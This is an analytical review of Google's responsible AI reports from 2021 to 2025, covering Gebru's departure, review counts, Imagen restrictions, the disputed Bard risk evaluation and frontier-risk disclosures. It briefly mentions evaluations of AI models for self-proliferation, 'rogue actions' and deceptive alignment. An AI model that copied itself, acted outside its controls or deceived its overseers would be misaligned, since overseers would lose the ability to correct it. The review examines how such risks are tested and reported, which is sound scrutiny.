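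More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google closed its inquiry into how it had handled the departure on 19 February 2021 without disclosing the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean apologised to staff and admitted that the company should have shown more sensitivity. Within hours, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. VentureBeat reported that Google accused her of multiple violations of its code of conduct. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. The 2021 edition does not mention Mitchell.

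Google's description of its response is more informative than its description of the event. The company listed a new process for reviewing research papers, human resources specialists for sensitive departures, a retention team that had more than doubled in size, and a single organisation for its responsible AI researchers. KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reported that Dean had promised most of these in February, so the edition confirms that Google believed it had carried them out. NDTV reported that Dean had admitted that the old paper review process had too many overlapping parts and that it was not always clear what counted as "sensitive" research. Google wrote that the new process was more consistent and transparent but did not describe its rules, so readers could not tell whether the same paper would now pass.

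Privacy is a weak explanation for the omission because Dean had already put his email about Gebru online, though companies have good reasons not to name former employees in corporate reports. Google could have stated the paper's subject and the disagreement over it in a sentence. Readers would then have known that, within about a year, Google had blocked an internal paper on the risks of large language models and its executive council had decided that the same technology needed a full review before launch. There is no evidence that one caused the other, but the two facts belong together in any account of how Google handled those risks.

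In the 2021 edition, Google also cited its own paper on the environmental impact of training large models, one of Gebru's four topics. The mid-2021 blog post summarised the paper as showing how to cut a model's training footprint by up to 99.9%. Google's researchers could evidently publish on the subject, but this paper was about solutions, so it does not show that they could publish criticism of the company's direction.

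### The 2022 edition: a new home for reviewers and a vague majority

In 2022, Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called this a "milestone moment" that would bring more centralised governance across its products. The move could plausibly give reviewers more authority, because a compliance office covers the whole company and does not depend on any one product's success. It could also lead them to focus on legal requirements, which were still few for AI. Google did not disclose the team's size, whom the office answered to, or whether it could stop a launch over a product leader's objection, so outsiders could not tell which effect was more likely.

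Google published more than before about how reviewers assessed risk. Reviewers had to consider how severe, likely and frequent a harm would be, first without any protective measures. They also had to weigh the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool could help patients who had no good alternative. They could then approve the project, approve it with recommendations, or ask for "more holistic rework". Google did not list refusal as an option, although it had clearly refused some projects.

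The 2021 edition gives no total for reviews. In 2022 Google again put the total at "hundreds" and named Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search among the teams that had asked for reviews. It also wrote that the "majority of reviews are approved for launch if the reviewers' suggestions are applied". That sentence is in a paragraph about ProFair, a group that tests products for fairness, so it may not cover every AI Principles review.

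Even if it does, the sentence is consistent with almost any refusal rate below one half. If, for example, 160 of 300 reviews ended in approval with suggestions, the other 140 could all be unconditional approvals, which would mean that reviewers refused nothing, or all be refusals, a rate of about 47%. A separate figure for refusals would have shown the actual rate.

As in 2019, Google was more precise about other matters, reporting that a volunteer scheme for AI Principles advisers had grown from 75 people to 423 and that employees rated a new course 4.5 out of 5.

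### Imagen and Parti

Imagen and Parti are Google models that create images from written descriptions. Their case study is the most informative in the 2022 report because it describes a restriction, pressure to relax it, an experiment and an eventual refusal to release.

Reviewers recognised that a system able to generate people could produce deepfakes, pornography, violent images and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked it from generating people even in internal tests. Employees trying the models were disappointed, especially because similar systems from other companies allowed images of people. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces to test whether existing software could recognise and block the photorealistic ones. Google reported that a face classifier worked well on generated images and loosened the rule to allow people as long as no photorealistic face appeared.

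Google openly acknowledged the influence of users and competitors here. The sequence of events also supports its claim that it relaxed the rule because of evidence. But Google published no error rate for the classifier. If the software missed 1% of photorealistic faces, it would have let through 200 of the 20,000. At 0.1% it would have let through 20, and at 10%, 2,000.

The new rule made deepfakes less likely but did not address stereotypes. Google had trained Imagen's language component on large amounts of uncurated text from the web, and researchers working on such image models relied on web data too. In small internal tests, they found:

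- a general bias towards generating people with lighter skin
- a tendency to match professions with Western gender stereotypes
- social and cultural biases in images of activities, events and objects, even without people
- lower ratings from human evaluators for images that portrayed people than for those that did not

Google gave these limitations as reasons for not releasing Imagen to the public "without further safeguards in place". A transparency report should contain this kind of disclosure, which gives unfavourable findings about a named model and connects them to a decision. The findings would be more useful with numbers, and Google itself described the tests as small. Google also did not define the further safeguards, so readers could not work out in advance what would justify a release. It did not report a separate outcome for Parti either, although it named Parti first in the case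 study.

Google began offering Imagen to cloud customers in 2023. That August, Google DeepMind announced SynthID, an invisible watermark identifying an image as AI-generated, for a limited number of those customers. The watermark can help expose a fake photograph, but it has no effect on the stereotypes that Google listed in the 2022 report.

The edition's other two case studies are less useful as evidence about reviews. One covers a set of Wikipedia biographies used to measure gender errors in translation. Researchers asked for a review and a fairness test, and reviewers recommended publishing a document on how the team had built the data. Using the set, researchers found that translation models that consider surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translate one sentence at a time. Google released the data, so other researchers can run the same test on their own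 models. The last case study covers a ten-point scale of skin tones, designed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk to replace a six-point scale that represented darker skin poorly. Google described no review decision about it.

### A published reading of the surveillance ban

The 2018 Principles rule out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", without naming the norms. The 2022 edition explained how Google was starting to interpret this. Working with BSR, the non-profit that had assessed Celebrity Recognition, Google settled on legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality as four minimum conditions from human rights law. Reviewers would ask what a system was for, who would use it, and what protections could reduce the harm. They might therefore reach different decisions about the same camera for a city government and a homeowner.

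Google suggested protections such as mandatory face blurring, channels for reporting misuse, and regular checks on whether customers were using a product as intended. These checks resemble BSR's 2019 recommendation that Google keep talking to Celebrity Recognition customers about how they used the tool.

These guidelines give outsiders criteria for criticising a real Google product, which the wording of the ban alone did not. However, Google was still piloting them and illustrated them with an easy case, Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite imagery. Reviewers concluded that its environmental benefits outweighed the potential harm. A contested sale of camera software to a police force would have shown much more clearly what Google permits.

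### Frontier risk in the two editions

Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 report names a severe frontier harm, states a capability threshold, or describes a test for either. The rule on large language models comes closest, but Google tied it to the launch of a type of technology, not to any dangerous capability a model might have. Google also warned in 2021 that "large multipod models", meaning models trained across several clusters of its AI chips, introduced new risks that it had to learn to understand, but it did not name any of them.

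In 2022, Google described expert red teaming of its image models and filters for "violent, dangerous, or illegal" requests. These measures addressed offensive content, deepfakes and personal data. Google also listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, known for its research on catastrophic risks, among its partners, but did not explain what they worked on together.

The risk assessment method Google published that year would have been a poor fit for such harms anyway. It multiplies severity by likelihood and frequency, so a remote chance of a catastrophe can score the same as a common nuisance. Google had not yet introduced the Frontier Safety Framework's thresholds, and in 2022 it described no other way for its reviewers to treat a potential disaster differently from a frequent minor fault.

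## Bard's launch, the 2023 report and the 2024 lifecycle paper

Bard was the first major product to test Google's 2021 rule that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review. According to Fortune (2023), Google announced the chatbot on 6 February 2023 as an "experimental conversational A.I. service". It ran on LaMDA, which Google had kept to limited trials the year before. Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March.

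Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from two newspaper investigations from April 2023, which both relied partly on anonymous employees. Google gave its own account in the 2023 edition, around the end of the year.

### Pressure on the executive council

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" that December. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reported that the company's agenda changed in nine days, after Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then had to persuade the ATRC, which had made the rule on language models, to drop its usual caution.

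Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a repost of the New York Times investigation from April 2023, also describes the meeting. Walker told the executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Part of this account comes from a recording of Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team and attended the meeting, describing it to her staff. The account is better supported than most of the reporting on Bard because Gennai is a named witness, although the article includes no reply from Walker.

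The Times had reported in January on an internal slide presentation about these plans. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023) quotes the opening of that article, which mentions more than 20 new products for the year. According to the Times, Google also meant to find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a "green lane" that would shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. Accounts differ on whether the green lane was still a proposal or already running. Google did not mention it in the 2023 edition.

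### Two accounts of the Bard evaluation

Before the launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Screenshots showed one employee calling Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard, and many agreed that its answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

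When an employee called the plan a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Pichai disagreed and pointed out that Google had worked on AI for a long time, as Fortune (2023) reported in early March.

That month, two reviewers from the Responsible Innovation team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. Gennai and people familiar with the process gave reporters different accounts of it.

| | Unnamed people | Gennai, on the record |
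|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers advised | They recommended blocking the release, because they believed Bard was not ready | Reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment |
| What Gennai did to the document | She removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms |
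| Who decided | Gennai overruled the evaluation | Senior leaders in product, research and business approved a "limited experimental launch" |

The two accounts agree that reviewers assessed Bard before its release, that Gennai changed their document, and that Google went ahead. Gennai's comment about experiments explains why a recommendation to block Bard would not have belonged in the document, so it is hard to read as a denial that the reviewers made one. The accounts disagree over whether the leaders who made the decision saw a softer assessment than the reviewers had written, and outsiders would need both versions of the document to settle that.

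Gennai's position can reasonably be defended, since many organisations ask specialists to describe risks and leave the decision to executives, who also consider the benefits. But this works only if the executives get the specialists' honest view of how bad the risks are.

Google's spokesman told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply the Principles. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others said managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products, a claim that rests entirely on unnamed people.

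### Was it a full review?

Google seems to have followed the rule in that a review took place. No public record shows that it was a full review, and there are three reasons to doubt that it was.

Google never defined "full". In 2022 it said a review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. If reviewers of an experiment could not advise on whether to proceed, they had less influence than that list implies.

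Google also called Bard an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if it had that label. The rule did not specify whether an experiment counted as a launch, though Google had put even LaMDA's small public trial through several reviews.

The third reason is that Google reported no ATRC decision on Bard, though it had reported the council's reviews of LaMDA. Gennai mentioned only "a group of senior leaders in product, research and business". The ATRC may have been that group, or may have approved the launch separately, but Google did not name the council in the 2023 edition.

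Google's earlier caution was real. In October 2023 Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of search, testified in the government's antitrust case that Google had held back its chatbot technology because concerns about factuality and toxicity made it "not quite yet responsible" to release. Fortune (2023) noted that this helped Google argue that it had not delayed to protect a monopoly. But three people told the Times that Google had also judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release after announcing it in 2020, which supports Raghavan's account.

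But employees complained about factual accuracy in February and March 2023, and this problem, which had justified waiting, remained when Google released Bard. Google answered that the limited release, guardrails, disclaimers and further training made Bard safer. That may be true, but the company published no figures showing how much safer.

### More than 500 reviews

In the 2023 edition, Google gave its first approximate total for AI Principles reviews since 2018. Google said it had "more than doubled" the number of reviews to "more than 500", and most concerned putting generative AI research models into products and features.

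Readers can estimate the 2022 total from the two statements. If the 2023 figure was just above 500, the 2022 figure was below 250. Google had described the 2022 total as "hundreds", which suggests at least 200, so the likely range is 200 to 250. If the 2023 figure was 590, the upper limit for 2022 would be 295.

The growth does not show that reviewers examined projects more closely. A hypothetical team with 1,000 working days a year for reviews could do 250 reviews of four days each or 500 of two days each, and the second total would look better in a report. A green lane would have this effect. Google did not publish how many people did the reviews or how long they took.

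The timing of reviews could also have raised the total. Doshi (2023), in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*, told a United States Senate forum on 1 November that the company had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early-stage AI work. If Google reviewed a product once as a design and again before launch, the total would rise without covering more products.

Google also claimed in the edition that it reviewed "all generative AI projects". In April, two employees had told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google may have made the reviews compulsory later in the year, which would help to explain the doubling, but it gave no date. The employees' account is odd in any case, because the rule on language models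 dated from 2021. They may have overlooked it, or it may have had little visible effect on the teams they knew.

The edition's other figures on responsible AI work are also activity counts.

| What Google counted | Figure in the 2023 edition |
|---|---|
| AI Principles reviews | More than 500, over double the 2022 total |
| Employees whose feedback helped with adversarial testing | More than 1,000, from 39 countries and regions |
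| Employees who had completed the Responsible Innovation Challenge, a training game | More than 20,000 |
| Employees who had completed a newer ethics game | About 1,800 |
| Product teams in ethics workshops | More than double since 2021 |
| Use of the internal AI Principles hub | More than double since 2022 |
| People at a public red-teaming event that Google joined | Over 2,000 |
| Research publications on responsible AI since 2012 | More than 200 |
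| Projects that reviewers changed, delayed or refused | Not given |

Google came closest to an outcome count in its fairness section, where it claimed to release public generative AI products "only after they have incorporated recommended or conditional mitigations". Taken literally, this means every team complied with every recommendation. Google withheld some details of its fairness testing for security reasons and gave no example of a product that had to wait, so readers can't test the claim.

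### How the reviews worked in 2023

Google was moving AI reviews into Enterprise Risk Management, its general system for managing business risk. The system would handle "first-line reviews" of AI issues and help the company meet new legal requirements, such as the European Union's AI Act. Some product areas ran their own specialised reviews with help from central teams. An earlier company-wide process checked early designs against laws, standards and the Principles.

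This resembles the January plan for teams to review their own work, though Google presented it as a way to handle more reviews. A good argument for it is that a small central team cannot know every product well, and the people building a product can often fix a problem sooner. But a product team has more reason than a central reviewer to want a launch. Google mentioned "senior-management oversight" of new issues without naming a committee or describing its powers. This was a step back from the 2021 edition, which described three tiers of reviewers.

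The edition gives more detail on the rules themselves. Google listed what its generative AI products must not create, including child sexual abuse material, hate speech, content that gives access to dangerous goods, and phishing. It allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses. An outsider could at least test Google's products against this list.

### Approvals, but no refusals

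The clearest review decision in the 2023 edition concerns Universal Dubbing, a service that translates a video and alters the speaker's lips to match. Someone could use it to make a convincing deepfake, but research with the University of Arizona found that it helped non-native English speakers learn faster. On that basis, reviewers approved it for research and education, and Google restricted access to authorised partners. As with Celebrity Recognition in 2019, Google relied on controlling who could use a risky tool.

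Google described a second, probably more important decision in a single paragraph. It had ruled out photorealistic images of people for Imagen in 2022. It later weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, and agreed to make the technology available "subject to strict testing and clear guardrails".

This changed Google's policy on one of the best documented restrictions in the series. Google explained the intended benefits and named filters and classifiers as the guardrails. It did not discuss the biases it had given in 2022 as reasons for withholding Imagen, so readers could not tell whether Google had fixed them or decided to accept them.

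**Lookout**, an app that describes images to blind people, is a more detailed case. The product team had to decide whether to mention a person's gender, which is useful to the user but easy to get wrong. It left gender out of the caption and let the model make a best guess if the user asked. Blind, low-vision and non-binary testers found this useful and respectful. Google admitted that the model would still make mistakes and that blind users would have to ask for details that sighted people get without effort. The account does not mention an AI Principles review, so it is better evidence of careful design than of oversight.

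Google also described a generative version of Search, which it first offered as an experiment and trained not to speak in the first person. The remaining case study, on Bard, covers the risk of offensive or inaccurate answers, the gradual launch, and testing with outsiders. Although Google promised in the introduction to share "tough lessons learned", the case study leaves out the employees' warnings and the dispute over the evaluation, both of which had been in the news for months. Google gave two dates for Bard's launch, "early 2023" in the case study and "May" on the page before it.

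### What the Bard appendix documents

The appendix is a pilot of what Google called a generative AI system card, which describes a model as part of a whole product. It covers the version of Bard launched in December 2023, which used a newer model, Gemini Pro. Google documented the outcome of Bard's review only in this card.

According to the card, Google's "AI Principles team" carried out a risk assessment and review. Its recommendations led to more testing of safety, accountability and inclusion, including trials by employees, before the first release and later updates. Google then listed the resulting measures:

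- explanations that Bard is for tasks such as brainstorming and first drafts
- a warning to double-check its answers
- a privacy notice telling people not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice
- a button for checking answers with Google Search
- channels for feedback

Users could confirm most of these by opening Bard, so this part of the edition is unusually easy to check. Most are notices to users, and none makes a wrong answer less likely, except perhaps the extra testing. The list combines the March launch with later updates, so it does not show what reviewers required before the first release. Google did not mention any reviewer requests that it had declined.

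In the card's one rough test result, Google reported that its technical measures fixed "a majority" of the text harms it had identified in Gemini Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. A majority could mean 51% or 99%. Bard's own filters would have blocked some of the remaining harmful answers, but Google did not report how many.

Google also wrote that its Trust & Safety team checked that the rate of unsafe answers met "launch goals", without stating the rate or the goals. Bloomberg's article gives a better idea of such goals. At a December 2022 meeting, Gennai told her team that child safety still had to reach 100% on Google's internal readiness scores, but that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness.

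### The first frontier-risk passages

Two passages in the 2023 edition meet this reference's test for frontier risk, and they are the first in the series to do so.

In one passage, Google wrote that it had begun to assess the cyber capabilities of large models, which could lead to cyber weapons. It was also developing new ways to evaluate the security risks of its largest Gemini model, and it had joined the United Kingdom's Biosecurity Leadership Council.

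The other is in a section on research, where Google named offensive cyber capabilities and strong manipulation skills as possible extreme risks and described two kinds of test that its DeepMind researchers had proposed. Dangerous capability evaluations test a model for harmful abilities, and alignment evaluations test for potential harmful outcomes. Google said these evaluations were "likely to inform" decisions about training, deploying and securing models.

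Neither passage includes a threshold or a result, and Google did not disclose whether it had run either kind of test on Gemini. For adversarial testing of the Gemini models in general, it referred readers to a separate technical paper.

Several other passages mention frontier models but do not meet the test. Google reported that it had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July and had helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety standards for the most advanced models. These passages name no severe harm, and Google did not report its progress on each White House commitment. Bloomberg had criticized Google's managers for preferring to talk about hypothetical uncontrollable AI instead of everyday harms. The 2023 edition, by contrast, has dozens of pages on everyday harms and two passages on extreme ones.

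### The lifecycle paper of May 2024

*End-to-end responsibility* divides responsible AI development into four phases. In the Research phase, Google studies possible harms and ways to prevent them. In the Design phase, it sets content rules and builds in protections such as filters and watermarks. The Govern phase covers risk assessment, red teaming and monitoring after launch, and the Share phase covers model cards, technical reports, and work with governments and other companies. Google's security framework applies throughout.

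The Govern phase replaces the yearly account of AI Principles reviews. Google explained that it assesses a model once as a general system and again when a team builds it into a product, because the risks can differ. For example, a medical app and a story-writing tool could use the same model but need different protections. This explains when Google assesses risk more clearly than most of the yearly editions do.

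However, the paper describes no individual review and gives no review total, though Google had counted more than 500 reviews six months earlier. It lists "common product mitigations" for language models without connecting them to a product, although several repeat the Bard appendix almost word for word. It also does not mention the system card that Google had piloted with Bard.

Google wanted to share practical advice with other developers through the paper, and did not present it as a yearly report. A process diagram may be more useful for that purpose than a tally. But Google published no other update in the series until February 2025, so it went more than a year without giving a new figure for reviews while it was adding generative AI to many of its products.

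The paper describes two outside checks. Google had hired Coalfire to assess its cloud AI platform and risk management against an American framework and an international standard. The paper contains no findings from this assessment because Google had announced it only in April. Google had also given the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute access to some of its most capable models, but did not report what the institute tested.

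Google also said it included standard academic benchmarks in its model cards to make its reporting "consistent and auditable". The four benchmarks it named test mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat them, but the tests measure how capable the model is, not how often it gives harmful answers. Google wrote that it was still working with MLCommons, an industry consortium, on a trial version of a safety benchmark.

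### New homes for the reviewers

Google also reported a reorganisation in the paper. In April 2024 it had moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust & Safety, the central department that deals with abuse and harmful content. Google said the changes would create clearer accountability and improve feedback between models, products and users.

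Google did not name the Responsible Innovation team in this account. The team had been in the compliance office since 2022, not in the research division, so it was probably one of the "other responsibility teams". In the lifecycle paper, Google did not explain why that arrangement needed to change or say whether anyone in compliance would still oversee AI reviews.

The new arrangement could improve reviews. According to the 2023 appendix, Trust & Safety had already tested Bard. Its staff also see what goes wrong after launch, so they have better information than a team that only reads proposals. Researchers at DeepMind could raise problems while a model is still in training. The drawback is that reviewers are less independent of the people whose work they assess. A safety researcher inside the laboratory now answers to the same organisation that wants to release the model, and Google did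 not describe any protection for a reviewer who objects.

The reorganisation also affected the reporting. Gennai, as head of Responsible Innovation, had helped to announce the 2022 edition. The foreword to the lifecycle paper came from Laurie Richardson, the vice president in charge of Trust & Safety. If Trust & Safety had taken over the reviews, it would have inherited the records behind the "more than 500" figure. Google did not say whether it had stopped keeping that count or only stopped publishing it.

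### Frontier risk without the framework

Google DeepMind published the FSF in the same month as the lifecycle paper, but Google did not mention it in the paper, possibly because the text was nearly finished when the framework came out. Readers who wanted to know how Google dealt with severe risks still had no pointer to its main policy on them.

One passage in the lifecycle paper meets the test for frontier risk. In it, Google cited DeepMind's 2023 proposal for an early warning system for new dangers, such as cybersecurity threats, from more powerful general-purpose models. In the 2023 edition, Google had expected these evaluations to inform its decisions. It now wrote that the proposal "is being used to inform decisions" about training, deployment and security, but gave no example of such a decision.

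## The February 2025 report and the change to the AI Principles

Google published its next yearly report on 4 February 2025 and rewrote the AI Principles the same day. The report has 17 pages, about a third as many as the 2023 edition. The lifecycle paper, published nine months earlier, had divided Google's work into Research, Design, Govern and Share. The new report instead uses Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, the four functions of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

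Google described its policies, launch requirements and documentation under Govern. Map covers research into risks and advice from outside experts. Measure covers red teaming and evaluations, which are structured tests of a model or product. Manage covers filters, security controls, gradual launches, watermarks and help for other developers.

Using an outside framework should make Google's report easier to compare with other companies' reports, but Google borrowed the framework's headings without its detail. *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) reports that Coalfire drew 72 assessment objectives from the same framework when it examined Google in late 2023. The 2025 report does not show how Google did on any of them. In its blog post that day, Google described the report as "based on" the framework, but the report's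 own wording, that it reflects the framework's "key concepts", is more accurate.

### A review system without reviewed projects

Google explained its reviews in earlier editions by describing particular projects, but in this one it described the general process. Models have to meet requirements on training data, performance and compliance with policy, and Google documents how it trained them. Applications have further requirements that depend on the product, its users and the type of output, so an application for minors may need parental supervision. Executives "with expertise in responsible AI" assess the test results, the protections and the risks before deciding whether to launch. After launch, Google looks for remaining or new problems.

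Applications that generate audiovisual content must include a robust way to trace their output, such as the SynthID watermark. This requirement is specific enough for outsiders to test on at least some of Google's products, because Google Image Search can recognise SynthID in images.

The sentence about executives is also clearer than Google's accounts of Bard about who decides on launches, namely people who have studied the test results and know the subject. But Google did not name the group or its members, or report whether it had ever refused a launch. The edition does not mention the ATRC or the Responsible Innovation team, or use the term "AI Principles review".

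The February 2025 report does not say how many reviews Google conducted, though Google had reported more than 500 for 2023. It also does not mention any project that reviewers delayed or refused. Google may have had a sensible reason to stop counting, since a total means less when each product goes through several checks before and after launch. But it could still have reported how many launches those checks delayed.

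Five case studies replace the old review cases. They cover model cards, AlphaFold 3 (a model that predicts the structure of molecules), Gemma (a family of models that anyone can download), the research assistant NotebookLM, and SynthID. Only the AlphaFold 3 study mentions an internal review of a particular project. A council of senior experts at Google looked at a safety assessment and "provided further feedback", which Google did not describe.

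The NotebookLM study shows how little the new cases disclose about decisions. Google tested the product with its own staff, asked 50 outside testers to keep diaries, opened a waiting list in the United States, and then expanded to more than 200 countries and territories. It said users' feedback helped the team put safety measures in place but named none of the measures. The last two stages it listed, a pilot for businesses and a paid subscription, are commercial milestones.

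### Four passages on frontier risk

Four passages in the February 2025 edition meet this reference's test for frontier risk, and three others come close. Two passages in the 2023 edition and one in the lifecycle paper meet the test.

| Page | Subject | Meets the test? | What Google left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The FSF | No | Any severe harm, threshold or test |
| 8 | Research on emerging risks, including biosecurity and self-proliferation | Barely | What the research found |
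| 10 | AlphaFold 3 and biosecurity | Yes | The risks that experts identified, and any changes that followed |
| 11 | Tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | The results |
| 12 | Tests of Gemma | Yes | The scores and the thresholds |
| 13 | Security risks, including model theft and "rogue actions" | No | Whether severe harm was in view |
| 14 | Grants from the AI Safety Fund, which Google co-founded | No | Any risk from Google's own models |

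The report gives the FSF two sentences on page 5 and mentions it by name on page 3. Google described the framework as preparation for "more powerful future AI models", following an approach proposed by the UK's AI Safety Institute. In the blog post, Google wrote that it had already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0, then its newest generation of models. The report omits this, so its readers would reasonably take the framework for a plan not yet in use. Google mentioned a recent update without explaining that the framework now addressed deceptive alignment. The report does not include the framework's thresholds, the CCLs.

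The report also gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a single sentence. Google checked the model before launch for several risks, including persuasion, cyberattacks, harm to children and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself without human help. In 2023 Google had described such tests only as a proposal that was likely to inform its decisions, so naming a model it had tested was progress. But the sentence doesn't give the results, so readers can't tell whether the model failed every dangerous task or came close to a threshold. It also doesn't mention Gemini 2.0.

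The first frontier-risk result in the series is for Gemma. Google tested the models for "dangerous capabilities" such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It reported that the results were "within acceptable thresholds" for its internal policies, and used the same phrase for its results on child safety, offensive content, stereotyping and memorised personal data.

The result is hard to interpret without the threshold. If a model answered 40 of 100 hazardous questions correctly, it would pass with a threshold of 50 and fail with a threshold of 30. The threshold matters more for Gemma than for Gemini because people can download Gemma and run it on their own computers, and Google cannot withdraw those copies if the threshold turns out to be too high.

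Google cited one outside test. It reported that a Gemma model achieved "strong" results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons that uses more than 24,000 prompts, some of them hidden from developers. This is better evidence than an internal test because MLCommons runs the benchmark and publishes grades. However, Google did not report the grade or the exact model, and it is a founding member of MLCommons. The benchmark covers conversations with vulnerable or malicious users and does not test whether a model could help a skilled person build a weapon.

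Google gives the most detail about AlphaFold 3. It consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as DNA synthesis, virology and national security. It then assessed the likelihood and impact of possible harms with outside help, and compared the model with tools and databases that scientists already had. That is the right comparison for judging how much a release adds to existing danger. The number of experts may overstate the consultation for the 2024 release, since Google counted consultations "over the course of AlphaFold's development", which began years earlier. Google also wrote that scientists can use "the majority" of the model's capabilities, but it did not identify the rest or say whether it withheld them for biosecurity reasons.

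Frontier risk takes up a small part of the edition. By a rough count, the sentences that touch on it outside the AlphaFold study, including those that fail the test, total about 270 of some 6,000 words, or 4.5%. Adding the whole AlphaFold page raises the total to about 630 words, or 10.5%, but that page also covers tutorials and scientific benefits.

### The figures on the "outcomes" page

Google titled page 4 "Summary of our responsible AI outcomes to date", but none of the figures there or elsewhere in the edition is an outcome count as this reference defines the term.

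| Figure | What it measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300+ | Research papers on responsibility and safety | Activity |
| 150+ | Exercises by the Content Adversarial Red Team | Activity |
| 19,000 | Security professionals who took a questionnaire on AI risks | Activity |
| 50+ | Outside experts consulted on AlphaFold | Activity |
| 10,000+ | Scientists who used AlphaFold tutorials | Activity |
| $120 million | Money for AI education and training worldwide | Spending |

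The number of papers is the easiest figure to check, since Google listed 19 recent ones by title and anyone can read them. In the 2023 edition, Google counted more than 200 publications since 2012. It gave no starting date in the 2025 report, but if it counted the same way, it added about 100 in a little over a year.

Google also did not say what period the 150 red-teaming exercises covered, how many weaknesses they uncovered, or how many of those it fixed before launch. The questionnaire gives each person who fills it in a personalised list of security risks, so its 19,000 users are evidence of interest in the tool but not evidence about Google's own systems. Google committed the $120 million but did not report how much it had spent.

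### The ISO certificates and Coalfire's rating

Page 4 also lists outside certification of the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, and a "mature" rating for Google Cloud's AI from an outside evaluator.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to handle AI risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that certification is voluntary. Accredited bodies carry out the audits, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The standard governs how an organisation works, while laws, contracts and circumstances define which risks are unacceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It can still have legal value, for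 example as evidence of due care in a negligence suit.

Google has described ISO/IEC 42001 certification in different ways. Google Cloud's compliance page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (6 December 2024) claims that the certificate shows that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly", which goes well beyond what an audit of a management system can establish. When Google Cloud received its certificate, Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, claimed more cautiously that certification "helps demonstrate" the company's commitment, though she added that it gave customers further assurance about quality, safety and ethics.

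Manfra also linked the certificate to coming regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on that law says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found more broadly that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas protecting the people a system affects can require something quite different.

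Google Cloud directs readers to a public database where they can confirm that the certificate exists. Google did not disclose its auditor's findings or fee. Companies ordinarily pay for voluntary certification themselves, so the auditor's client is the company it examines, though this does not make the audit worthless.

Coalfire's rating is weaker evidence than the certificates. Its assessment covered only Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform on which customers build and run AI models. Part of the assessment was a readiness check, which rehearses an ISO audit through interviews about how the organisation meets the standard. Pote and colleagues explained that such a check classifies gaps as major or minor so that the client can fix them before the real audit, but they did not publish how many Coalfire found at Google. They did report useful observations, including that Google combined automated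 tests, human judgement and red teaming to monitor unfair or inaccurate output. The published method does not include independent testing of the models.

The word "mature" comes from Google's account of Coalfire's evaluation. *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, by Manfra and Godfrey, uses it in the headline but gives no scale or score. The body of the article uses it only when quoting a Coalfire assessor, who called Google's AI Principles a "mature foundation" and dated them back "more than a decade", although Google had issued them less than six years earlier.

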